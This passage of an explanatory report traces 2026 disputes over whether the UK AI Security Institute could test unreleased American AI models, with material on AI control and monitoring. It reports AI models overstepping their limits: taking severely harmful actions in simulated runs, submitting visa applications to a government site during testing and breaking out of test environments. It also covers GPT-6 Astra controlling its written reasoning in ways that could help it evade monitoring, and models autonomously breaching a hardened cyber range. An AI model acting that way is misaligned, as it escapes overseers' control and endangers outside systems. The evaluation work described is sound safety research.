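It was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the European Union declined to comment and that Britain did not respond to several requests. The framework's text was secret, so allied governments outside the process had no published rule to consult.

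### How voluntary requests came to bind

The Anthropic directive was a legal order that named two models, cited the laws behind it and threatened penalties, so Anthropic obeyed while publicly disagreeing. It also gave opponents something specific to challenge in court. The GPT-5.6 request threatened no penalty, and OpenAI could in principle have refused. Because OpenAI had agreed to the limits, a court would also have had much less to review.

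Officials said throughout the summer that companies were free to choose. But at the July hearing, a congressman questioned whether the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order, according to S&P Global. Because Kessler runs export controls and was speaking on the record, his answer is the clearest evidence that the threat of those controls backed the voluntary process.

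Anthropic had a particular reason to take that threat seriously, because refusing to cooperate could put its existing products at risk. Lutnick had lifted the controls on the company in return for promises that extended to future models, and had said that he could reimpose them. Anthropic itself had said in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe launches, through a transparent and fair process that was set out in law and based on technical facts.

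As far as is publicly known, OpenAI had made no comparable deal. It said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, but called its limited launch the best path to wider availability within weeks. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI must have noticed what happened to Anthropic, and that the export controls were an implicit threat to every developer.

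That explanation is incomplete. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. In mid-June, an official also told The Information that there was no plan to extend the controls to other companies. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), another person familiar with the framework discussions gave a simpler motive, that companies wanted to be in the government's "good graces".

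Critics across the political spectrum said the result resembled licensing. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", according to Nolan. Under a licensing law, applicants would normally know what they must do, who decides and how to appeal. In the summer of 2026, companies could not be sure which part of the government was in charge, since the Anthropic directive came from the Commerce Department and the OpenAI request from the White House.

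No published rule in August prevented a developer from giving AISI an unreleased model. But the Office of the National Cyber Director, which was reportedly behind the September request, had already helped make the June request about GPT-5.6.

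## What did the White House ask of developers in September 2026?

AISI missed out on a new American model more than three weeks before the press reported any request from the White House. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released its newest model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 went on general sale, including through Amazon's cloud business (AWS, 2026). Claude Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model with its full abilities in cybersecurity and biology, went only to organisations Anthropic had approved.

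### The model AISI did not receive

All of those organisations were American. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations". Anthropic added that it was working with the US government to bring in more partners, in the US and abroad, "as quickly as possible". It ran separate access programmes for defensive security specialists and life scientists, and said it had developed the life sciences programme with the government.

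About a week after the launch, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given AISI Mythos 5.1 to test. Other outlets relayed the story on 9 September. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the newspaper said that Anthropic had declined to submit the model but had given access to similar organisations in the United States. ITPro and Jones wrote that Anthropic had never before left AISI out of pre-release testing.

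British officials could presumably use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but only Anthropic could supply Mythos 5.1 or a version of Fable 5.1 with its safeguards off.

AISI was used to much closer cooperation. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) notes that a year earlier Anthropic had described giving government researchers internal security information and non-public versions of its models at several stages of development. The researchers looked for ways around early safeguards, and Anthropic used their findings to change its defences.

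An outside check would have been especially useful for Mythos 5.1. In its own assessment, Anthropic found that the model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, but warned that the test did not predict real-world behaviour. AISI had found such harmful actions in its tests of Mythos 5, but had no chance to check the improvement before Mythos 5.1 was released.

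The British government publicly played the matter down. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". The spokesperson said AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, the week before, and that Britain would keep testing the most advanced models. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model, according to Stan.

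Officials were more worried in private. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and inside AISI. Some officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) described a fear that only Washington would review frontier AI in future.

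Anthropic did not explain its decision. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that the company had not linked the decision to AISI's July findings about Mythos 5. Neither side said whether AISI would get the model later. At this stage the reports presented the decision as Anthropic's own and did not mention a White House request.

### A delay or a stop?

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. It attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. The report came two days after Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations.

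Politico had two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to the Reuters summary in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September. Since the American official also defended the request instead of denying it, it is fairly certain that the White House made one, though its exact terms are less certain.

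Politico reported that the White House asked developers to wait until the Americans had done their own tests before sharing models with AISI. AISI could still examine a model before its launch if the American testers finished early enough. The Telegraph's October report, which The Straits Times relayed through Reuters, described a request not to share new models with AISI "before release". Under that wording, AISI would have lost pre-release testing altogether.

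Politico's version is probably more accurate. Its reporters were writing about the request itself, and an official explained it to them, while the Telegraph described it briefly in a story about the request's withdrawal. The two versions could have the same result in practice, because an American review under the August framework could last until the launch. The reports do not say whether the September request had the framework's 30-day limit, or any limit.

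They also do not specify when the American review would be complete. The government might only have needed time to run its tests, or it might have wanted to be satisfied with the results before the model went abroad.

The official's reasons do not settle how long AISI would have had to wait. The official told Politico that the White House wanted American reviews to come first "because they're American companies". The official also said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. This presumably meant giving Americans a chance to find and fix weaknesses in their own networks before anyone abroad had a model that could exploit them. If AISI also had to wait for those fixes, which can take much longer than testing a model, its wait would have continued after the American tests ended.

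### Who had to comply, and why they might

Politico named two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Telegraph referred to "developers such as" those two, which could include others. The official's reasoning would be hard to apply to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.

None of the accounts mentions a licence requirement, a legal order or a penalty for refusing, so either company could apparently still have legally given AISI a model after the request.

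But both companies had seen the administration impose export controls on Anthropic in June. The October news story hints at how developers understood the September request, since it opens by saying that American developers can now give Britain early access "without running afoul of" the Trump administration. Those words are a journalist's, not an official's, but they imply that a developer who shared a model in September risked trouble with the White House.

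Neither company said publicly whether it had agreed. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The White House did not reply to either outlet, so the only defence of the request came from Politico's unnamed official. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far, citing Mythos 5.1 as a sign. Stan's account mentions no similar sign from OpenAI.

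*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) went further than this evidence allows in reporting that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The second model would be Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched on 22 September, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly connected Politico's report with these launches, but neither company had confirmed the connection when the article appeared. The only withheld model that Stan names is Mythos 5.1. Anthropic may have withheld Opus 5.5 from AISI too, but Kelly's article does not establish this.

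### When did the White House ask?

Politico's story shows when the request became public, but not when ONCD made it. If ONCD made the request in mid-September, it could not have been the reason for what Anthropic did on September 1.

The senior official implied that the request was not new, calling it "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic's launch announcement gives this some support, since the company was already working with the government on access for international partners. But the announcement was about organisations that would use Mythos 5.1 and did not mention government testers.

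Any such policy would have been recent, since the June request to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 was the first of its kind, according to Axios. That request concerned which customers could use the model, and reports of it did not mention foreign testers.

AISI's record of access helps to narrow the dates. AISI saw both Claude Mythos Preview, which launched in April, and Mythos 5 before launch. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), so the last known case of Anthropic giving AISI a new model early was less than three months before the company withheld Mythos 5.1. ITPro wrongly reported that AISI had received Mythos 5 when it launched in April.

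AISI was still running Mythos 5 in late July, when its security team detected the incident in AISI's cyber tests. Ticong points out that Anthropic had by then also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, yet AISI could still test it. A general restriction to American users therefore does not by itself explain why AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1. Something probably changed between late July and 1 September. The White House finished its framework in that period, but as far as is publicly known, the framework does not mention AISI.

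### The test of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability on OpenAI's own scale. AISI tested Astra before the launch, and OpenAI published some of the results, although a policy meant to protect American systems from new models would surely cover Astra.

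Those results concern the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers read this reasoning to catch a model planning something harmful, so a model that can do without it, or control what it contains, is harder to monitor. AISI measured the difficulty, in minutes, of the mathematics problems a model could solve half the time without writing out any reasoning. The figure was about 31 minutes for Astra and under 4 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that Astra's figure might be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

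Astra was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning. When AISI restricted what the reasoning could contain, Astra complied 93% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%. AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra could do so.

OpenAI's interface gives users summaries of the model's reasoning, but AISI also found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing in long simulated cyber tasks. AISI intended to rely on them to monitor its own cyber tests.

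AISI said in the system card that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. It did not complete its tests of how easily Astra could be monitored when working as an agent. The Cabinet Office said on 9 September that AISI had tested Astra "only last week". Taken literally, this means the testing took place no earlier than 31 August, three days before the launch.

Having to wait for American testers to go first would explain AISI's late start. But OpenAI may instead have been in a hurry to launch, or finished the model late, so the shortage of time isn't good evidence of a US-first rule.

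### Which explanation fits the dates?

If the White House made its request by the end of August, OpenAI could have complied by letting the Americans test Astra first and giving it to AISI for the last few days. This would reconcile AISI's access with the official's claim about every new frontier model, but only if the Americans had finished with Astra before AISI began. Neither OpenAI nor the government has confirmed that they had in the accounts of the request.

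Mythos 5.1 is harder to explain as a delay of this kind. American organisations were using the model from 1 September. If the government had tested it before that date, AISI's wait should have been over by then. Yet in late September the press was still treating the model as held back by Anthropic. Either the American tests continued for weeks after the release, or the White House wanted something beyond testing, such as time to secure American systems.

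ONCD may instead have made its request after 3 September. AISI's test of Astra would then need no special explanation, because OpenAI would not yet have received a request. But the official's description of a standing policy would be at least exaggerated, and Anthropic would have needed another reason to withhold Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic may have held the model back from AISI out of caution, without anyone asking, because it had promised in June to cooperate with the US government on future models. OpenAI is not known to have made a similar promise, which could explain why the two companies treated AISI differently in the same week. However, the published terms of Anthropic's promise do not mention foreign testers.

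Anthropic's pause on outside cyber testing is a weaker explanation. The company had resumed such tests by 31 August, the day before the launch, so AISI may have had no time to test Mythos 5.1's cyber abilities before release. But the pause cannot explain why AISI would still have lacked the model weeks later. No source links the July incident to the White House's request.

An early request fits best with what the senior official said and with Politico's view that Anthropic was complying. The request most likely came in August, when the administration was settling its review plan with the companies. We inferred that date, and a dated message from ONCD to either company could show that it is wrong.

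## What was reversed in October 2026, and why?

On 11 October 2026, The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn its September request, which Politico had revealed 17 days earlier. Reuters relayed the story in The Straits Times, writing that American developers could again give the British government early access to their models without getting into trouble with the White House.

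The change allowed developers to share models but did not require them to. The White House could only drop its own objection, and each company still had to decide whether to hand over a model. Some other outlets made the change sound bigger than it was. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that the administration had "reinstated" AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Russian business daily Kommersant went a little further in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), reporting that AISI would now receive models from these companies before release.

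The Telegraph named Google DeepMind, while Politico and Reuters named only OpenAI and Anthropic. If AISI had lost access to DeepMind's models, the September request covered more companies than Politico reported. The Telegraph may instead have been listing the main companies whose models AISI tests. There is no known case of DeepMind withholding a model from AISI because of the request.

### How strong is the evidence?

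All these accounts of the reversal come from one newspaper article, so its repetition by other outlets doesn't make it more reliable. Butcher also cites The Guardian, but attributes the restored access only to The Telegraph. Reuters, Butcher and Kommersant did not describe The Telegraph's sources, or even say whether they were British or American. The September request was better supported because officials on both sides had confirmed it, though anonymously.

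Nobody confirmed the reversal on the record at the time, and neither government nor any of the three companies appears to have done so since.

Even so, the central claim is probably true. The White House could easily have denied a false report, and such a report would have helped Britain little, because a developer worried about Washington's reaction would presumably have checked before sharing a model. The details are less certain, because most readers got them from short, hurried summaries.

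Some of those summaries contain mistakes. Kommersant still placed AISI in the science department, which the government had broken up in July. It also dated the White House's decision to late September and wrote that Anthropic restricted AISI's access to Mythos 5.1 after the request. Those two claims cannot both be right, because the Financial Times had reported by 9 September that AISI did not have the model. Butcher also wrote that the White House's action prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, which would support the view that the request came before the model's launch on 1 September. But Butcher dated the action only to "last month" and called it an order, which no other evidence supports.

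### What did the reversal cover?

It is not publicly known whether a written decision exists. The request may have been made by phone or in a meeting, and the White House could have withdrawn it the same way. Without a written decision, a developer would have nothing to show if another part of the government later objected to its sharing a model. Anthropic had reason to worry about that after the export controls it faced in June.

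The accounts do not name the official who made the decision either. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) could have changed its position, or someone more senior could have overruled it.

A bigger unknown is whether American testers must still go first. The White House may have dropped that rule, letting AISI start testing whenever a developer is ready, or it may have kept the rule and agreed only that AISI would get each model at some point before launch. Reuters describes the withdrawn request as one not to share models "before release", which fits either possibility. If the rule remains, AISI might have only a few days with a model, as it apparently had with GPT-6 Astra in September.

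RIA Novosti's *США вернули Британии доступ к новым моделям ИИ от OpenAI и Anthropic* (2026) seems to favour the first reading. It reports that the United States had restored Britain's access to new models before checks on them were complete. If these were American checks, AISI no longer had to wait for them. But the Russian phrase leaves unclear whose checks they were, and may just be a loose way of saying "before release". RIA Novosti is also a Russian state news agency summarising a British newspaper, so its wording is weak evidence about American policy.

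None of the accounts of the reversal mentions the August review framework, so the White House could have dropped its request about AISI while still encouraging companies to submit models to American reviewers first.

The reversal may not cover Mythos 5.1. The reports concern new or unreleased models, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations almost six weeks earlier. Officials may have meant to include it, since it was the only model AISI was known to have missed. But Anthropic never explained why it withheld the model from AISI. If it did so because of the White House's request, the reversal removed that reason, but any reasons of its own could still have applied.

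It is also not known whether the White House attached conditions, such as a promise from Britain to share its results or protect the models in a particular way.

### Did the minister's lobbying work?

The US reportedly reversed course because of lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Butcher and Kommersant both attribute this to The Telegraph. Narayan had taken the post only that summer, when Andy Burnham became prime minister. In July the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, wrote that it was unclear whether Britain would have access to the most advanced AI, and on what terms. It quoted Narayan's warning that countries had "a narrow window to decide whether they shape AI or get shaped by it".

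Narayan had a strong motive to act. According to Kommersant, The Telegraph described the White House's request as a serious blow to Burnham's plan to make Britain a world leader in regulating AI. A government would struggle to lead on AI regulation if its own experts could not examine the most important models.

Almost nothing is known about the lobbying. Butcher calls it "behind-the-scenes", and neither account specifies which Americans Narayan approached, when, or what he offered. Both accounts place the reversal after the lobbying without showing that the lobbying caused it.

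The story appeared the day before Narayan gave a speech on AI security in London, and The Telegraph also had details of what he would announce. British officials were therefore probably briefing journalists that weekend, and they may have supplied the account of the lobbying too. The account could still be true, since they would know what the minister had done. But they would know much less about why the White House changed its mind, and they would have good reason to credit their own side.

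Britain had tried something similar in June, without success. After the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Keir Starmer's government spent days asking Washington for an exemption, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. One source told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain. American officials indicated that any easing of the controls would more likely apply to every country, and on 30 June they eased them for all countries.

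The October request was easier to grant than the June one. In June, Britain wanted an exception to a legal order, and other allies could have demanded the same. In October, it wanted one government body to resume testing that it had done for years, and the White House only had to drop an informal request. So lobbying may have worked in October even though it failed in June. The June failure does suggest that being a close ally was not enough by itself, and that in October the White House either saw little harm in giving way or had some further reason to do so.

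### Was Washington taking a softer line?

Reuters interpreted the change more broadly, as a sign of "a softer stance" by the administration on international AI safety efforts. It also wrote that Trump's resistance to binding safety requirements appeared to be shifting. As evidence of that shift, it cited a 9 October statement in which Trump's new AI task force told developers to report security incidents involving their models. Reuters did not attribute the interpretation to any official.

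Trump had announced the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission were to head it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The administration prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and Trump had ordered federal agencies to use it on 29 September.

The task force was responding to an incident at Anthropic. On 8 October the company told the State Department that during testing, one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said its systems were not compromised. The next day the task force told Axios that disclosing and fixing such incidents is a national security obligation for AI companies, not a voluntary step.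 Aydogan (2026), relaying the Axios report in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, noted that the statement set out no penalties or means of enforcement.

The task force's leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the group's vice chairs, was to build a reporting system that would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

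All this was a firmer line towards AI companies. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the statement a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over them. As Reuters pointed out, the statement was hard to reconcile with Trump's earlier opposition to binding rules. But it concerned what companies must tell the American government, and none of these reports mentions passing the information to Britain or any other ally. The White House could just as easily have sought more control over developers while keeping its restriction on AISI.

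The statement on incidents and the reversal might still have had a common cause. By early October, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed tests in which their models got into outside systems or beyond their test environments. Officials worried by these incidents could reasonably have wanted both faster reports and more testers. This is an inference, and there is no sign that the task force took part in the decision about AISI. Its leaders had already issued the statement, but the task force did not hold its first official meeting or adopt its charter until 15 October, four days after The Telegraph's story.

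According to Stan, the meeting started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology, which would end in mid-February 2027. The task force agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models. The meeting did not lead to tougher rules, and Bloomberg, citing a White House account, reported that members did not discuss any new laws or regulations.

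### What did the companies promise in September?

The strongest evidence against a general change of mind is an agreement Trump made with the industry less than two weeks before the reversal. On 29 September, he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text is 308 words long, according to *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

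Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives the fullest account of its terms. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they find
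- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of the above

The companies also promised to make sure their models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways, and to meet regularly to agree on standards. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. The accord itself creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding".

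Neither Mascellino's account nor other reports of the terms mention AISI, foreign governments or foreign testers. The accord's third layer is closest to AISI's work, because AISI is independent of the companies and its tests of safeguards and internal monitors resemble what an outside evaluator would do. But the accord is about whether a company's controls work, while much of AISI's testing measures how dangerous a model would be without them. AISI also has a policy of not declaring any system safe, so a company that wanted an auditor's approval would have to get it elsewhere.

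Later reporting suggests that the companies would use paid auditors. On 3 December the task force's chairs and company representatives agreed on deadlines for the accord's four main goals, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Companies do not hire AISI, so they could meet this deadline without giving the institute any models.

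Trump presented the accord as a way for the industry to govern itself. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed but called it only "a start". David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a senior position on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that it was "no substitute for hard law". In a post that the same story quotes, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

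According to Kommersant, Trump had also said that "globalist" organisations should not meddle in the development of American models. The newspaper gave no date or occasion for the remark, so it may not have been about AISI. It fits better with Burnham's pledge at the United Nations to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek common international safety standards. AISI is one country's testing body and sets no rules for American companies, so an administration could oppose international regulation and still let AISI test models.

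Butcher called the restored access a big win for Britain but expected the two governments to clash over regulation immediately, because Narayan was about to argue publicly that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. If the White House had been moving towards the British view of AI safety in general, there should be other signs, such as a role for allied governments in the accord or the August framework, but none has been reported. The reversal is therefore almost the only evidence for the softer stance on international safety that is supposed to explain it.

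### Explanations nobody has given

The accord suggests a simpler reason for the reversal, though no official is known to have given it. If companies were to police themselves and choose their own outside evaluators, it made little sense for the White House to tell them to keep models from a tester they had worked with for years. On this view, the administration dropped the request because it preferred to leave companies alone, not because its attitude to international cooperation had changed. But the White House had accepted the same contradiction all summer, when it talked about voluntary action while asking companies to limit their launches, and this explanation doesn't account for that.

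American officials may also have decided they wanted the British results. AISI was better funded than its American counterpart, and it was investigating the July incident with Mythos 5, the kind of event the task force now wanted to hear about. But AISI's work was just as useful in September, when the White House was defending the request, so this explains the reversal only if something made that work more valuable within about two weeks. The visa incident could have done so, though it became public only two days before The Telegraph's story.

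The reversal may also have come from a change in who was making decisions. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, became chair of the task force a week earlier. He relies on British cooperation in other areas, so he might have thought that shutting out AISI, which works closely with Britain's security agencies, would do more harm than good. However, ONCD kept its role in AI policy. Stan reports that Clayton and ONCD's head, Sean Cairncross, were to jointly run the task force's working group on the accord.

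The Americans may also have simply finished their reviews. If they had tested the models then in question and secured their own systems against them, their objection to sharing those models would have ended without any change of policy. However, the Telegraph reported a reversal, and finishing the reviews of one group of models would not have withdrawn the rule, which the official who defended the request in September had described as applying to every new frontier model.

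A journalist could have mistaken AISI regaining access to one model for the White House withdrawing the rule, particularly if a British source said only that AISI was getting its access back. If the journalist was mistaken, AISI would have to wait again for the next American model. If the White House had withdrawn the rule, AISI could start testing that model while the Americans were still working on it.

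## Has British testing before release resumed?

AISI was testing an unreleased American model about a month after The Telegraph's story. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI ran an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest cyber range from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI launched the model on 17 November. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that OpenAI told The Guardian AISI had tested a pre-deployment version.

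Anthropic also appears to have let AISI test unreleased models again. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for the models Anthropic released on 9 November. Its list of contents, which follows the card's numbering, includes a section called "UK AISI Testing".

OpenAI may never have stopped sharing unreleased models with AISI. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra shortly before its launch on 3 September. OpenAI then pulled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1, at the end of that month (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*), so the next OpenAI flagship that AISI could have missed testing was GPT-6.2 Astra.

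| Model | Release in 2026 | Did AISI have it before release? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April, to approved organisations | Yes | AISI's April report on its cyber tests |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes | Anthropic's statement of 12 June; a minister in the House of Lords |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July, after a limited launch on 26 June | Not established | AISI's incident report shows only that it was running the model in late July |
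| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to approved American organisations | No | Financial Times, relayed by Jones and ITPro |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | System card from OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Probably | Section heading in the system card, listed by Mowshowitz |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Yes | Constantin; OpenAI's comment, relayed by Thesis9 |
| Gemini 4 | By early December | Not established | None |

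Google DeepMind's research agreement with AISI does not show that the company handed over Gemini 4 or any other particular model.

### What AISI saw of Anthropic's models

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are again one model with different safeguards. Mowshowitz published his review two days after the launch, so AISI must have done its testing by then. Developers normally use a system card to report tests from before a launch, so AISI very probably had the model before 9 November.

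The heading gives no dates, so it does not show whether AISI had the model for weeks or only a few days. Its placement shows that AISI tested alignment, which concerns whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The section is in the card's alignment chapter, after sections on sandbox escapes, self-serving bias and honesty. AISI may also have tested cyber abilities, which the card covers in a separate chapter, but this section is not evidence that it did.

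AISI is not known to have received Mythos 5.1. Its October inquiry into the July incident covered Anthropic's newest models, but these may have been Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which were already on general sale and required no special access. American organisations used Mythos 5.1 for about ten weeks before its successor came out, apparently without any British testing.

### The Zero Energy range

AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and a technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range that simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the American security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

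AISI built a weak route into earlier ranges, such as The Last Ones, for the model to find. It built none into Zero Energy, so a model could get through only by finding a weakness the builders had not planned.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a company network with three separate systems for managing Windows accounts and computers, one each for the corporate, management and research parts of the company. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and security software runs on the machines. The model starts on a computer that has hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no network login.

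Its goal is to take control of the research systems by recovering the password hash of their main administrator account. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows networks an attacker can often use it in place of the password. AISI gave the models this goal but no hints about how to reach it.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut its twelfth run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Luck is a much smaller concern here than with Mythos Preview's three successes in ten on The Last Ones. A model with a 78% chance of solving the range in each run would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

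The two Astra models differed more in time and money. Half of GPT-6 Astra's runs took longer than 42.6 hours, and the median cost was $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra brought those medians down to 15.4 hours and $168. The five hours in Constantin's headline come from the model's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9 points out that some coverage compared the five hours the model took to break into the network with the five months AISI took to build it, which are different tasks.

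Both Astra models treated the defences as a research problem, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote on X that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

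OpenAI had given GPT-6.2 Astra the same cyber rating as GPT-6 Astra: "Critical", the highest on its scale. One criterion for that level is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack from start to finish on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal. AISI concluded that its results support the rating. This outside check is useful because a developer has commercial reasons to favor a higher or lower rating for its own models.

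### How far the result can be trusted

AISI had misconfigured a router in the range, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected services directly, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI says the models in effect began as an attacker who already had a foothold.

The result is therefore weak evidence that either model could break into such a company from the internet. It is better evidence of what the models could do once inside, which is still worrying because real intruders often get in by tricking an employee. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

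The network also had no person or AI system watching for intruders or responding to them, though its security software could react automatically. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted more than 15 hours, long enough for a competent security team to notice something. AISI did not test whether the model could stay hidden.

Some of the defences were also weaker than a careful company's would be. AISI had switched off several Windows protections because they did not work well on simulated machines. These included Credential Guard, which protects login secrets such as password hashes. The models had to recover a password hash, so switching it off may have made their task easier. The systems' security updates dated from before September 2026 and were at least two months out of date when GPT-6.2 Astra attacked them.

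The network was small, ran entirely on the company's own machines, and had no real users. Most organisations now rely on cloud services, which give an attacker more ways in but also much more to search through.

Other features of the test probably made the models look less capable than they are. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve them. Even GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved the range with more time or different instructions. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which may be the more likely danger in the near term.

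AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as it had in its earlier cyber tests. The public version of GPT-6.2 Astra is meant to refuse much of this work. OpenAI offers a more permissive version only to approved security users through its Daybreak programme, and monitors their use.

### Which tests came before release?

Of the three models AISI tested on the Zero Energy range, only GPT-6.2 Astra is known to have been tested before its launch. The other two were probably already on sale. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, when AISI was probably still building the range, and GPT-6 Astra came out while AISI had stopped its most dangerous cyber tests for its own reasons.

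After the July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had made the security changes it had promised. It explains why in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October. AISI finished the first phase of the changes with help from the NCSC, and announced that it could resume most of its testing that week.

AISI's pause was in effect when GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September. The table of contents of OpenAI's system card lists AISI evaluations of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it, which were less risky work. The Zero Energy result for GPT-6 Astra came out three months after customers got the model. AISI's pause and the time it needed to build the range probably explain more of that delay than the White House's request does.

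There are no Zero Energy results yet for Anthropic or Google models, though AISI expects to test other developers' models in future. One possible obstacle is Anthropic's condition that testers confirm beforehand that a challenge has a solution. The range has no planted route, so unless human experts had already found a way through, AISI could hardly have met this condition before OpenAI's models solved it.

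### A week before launch

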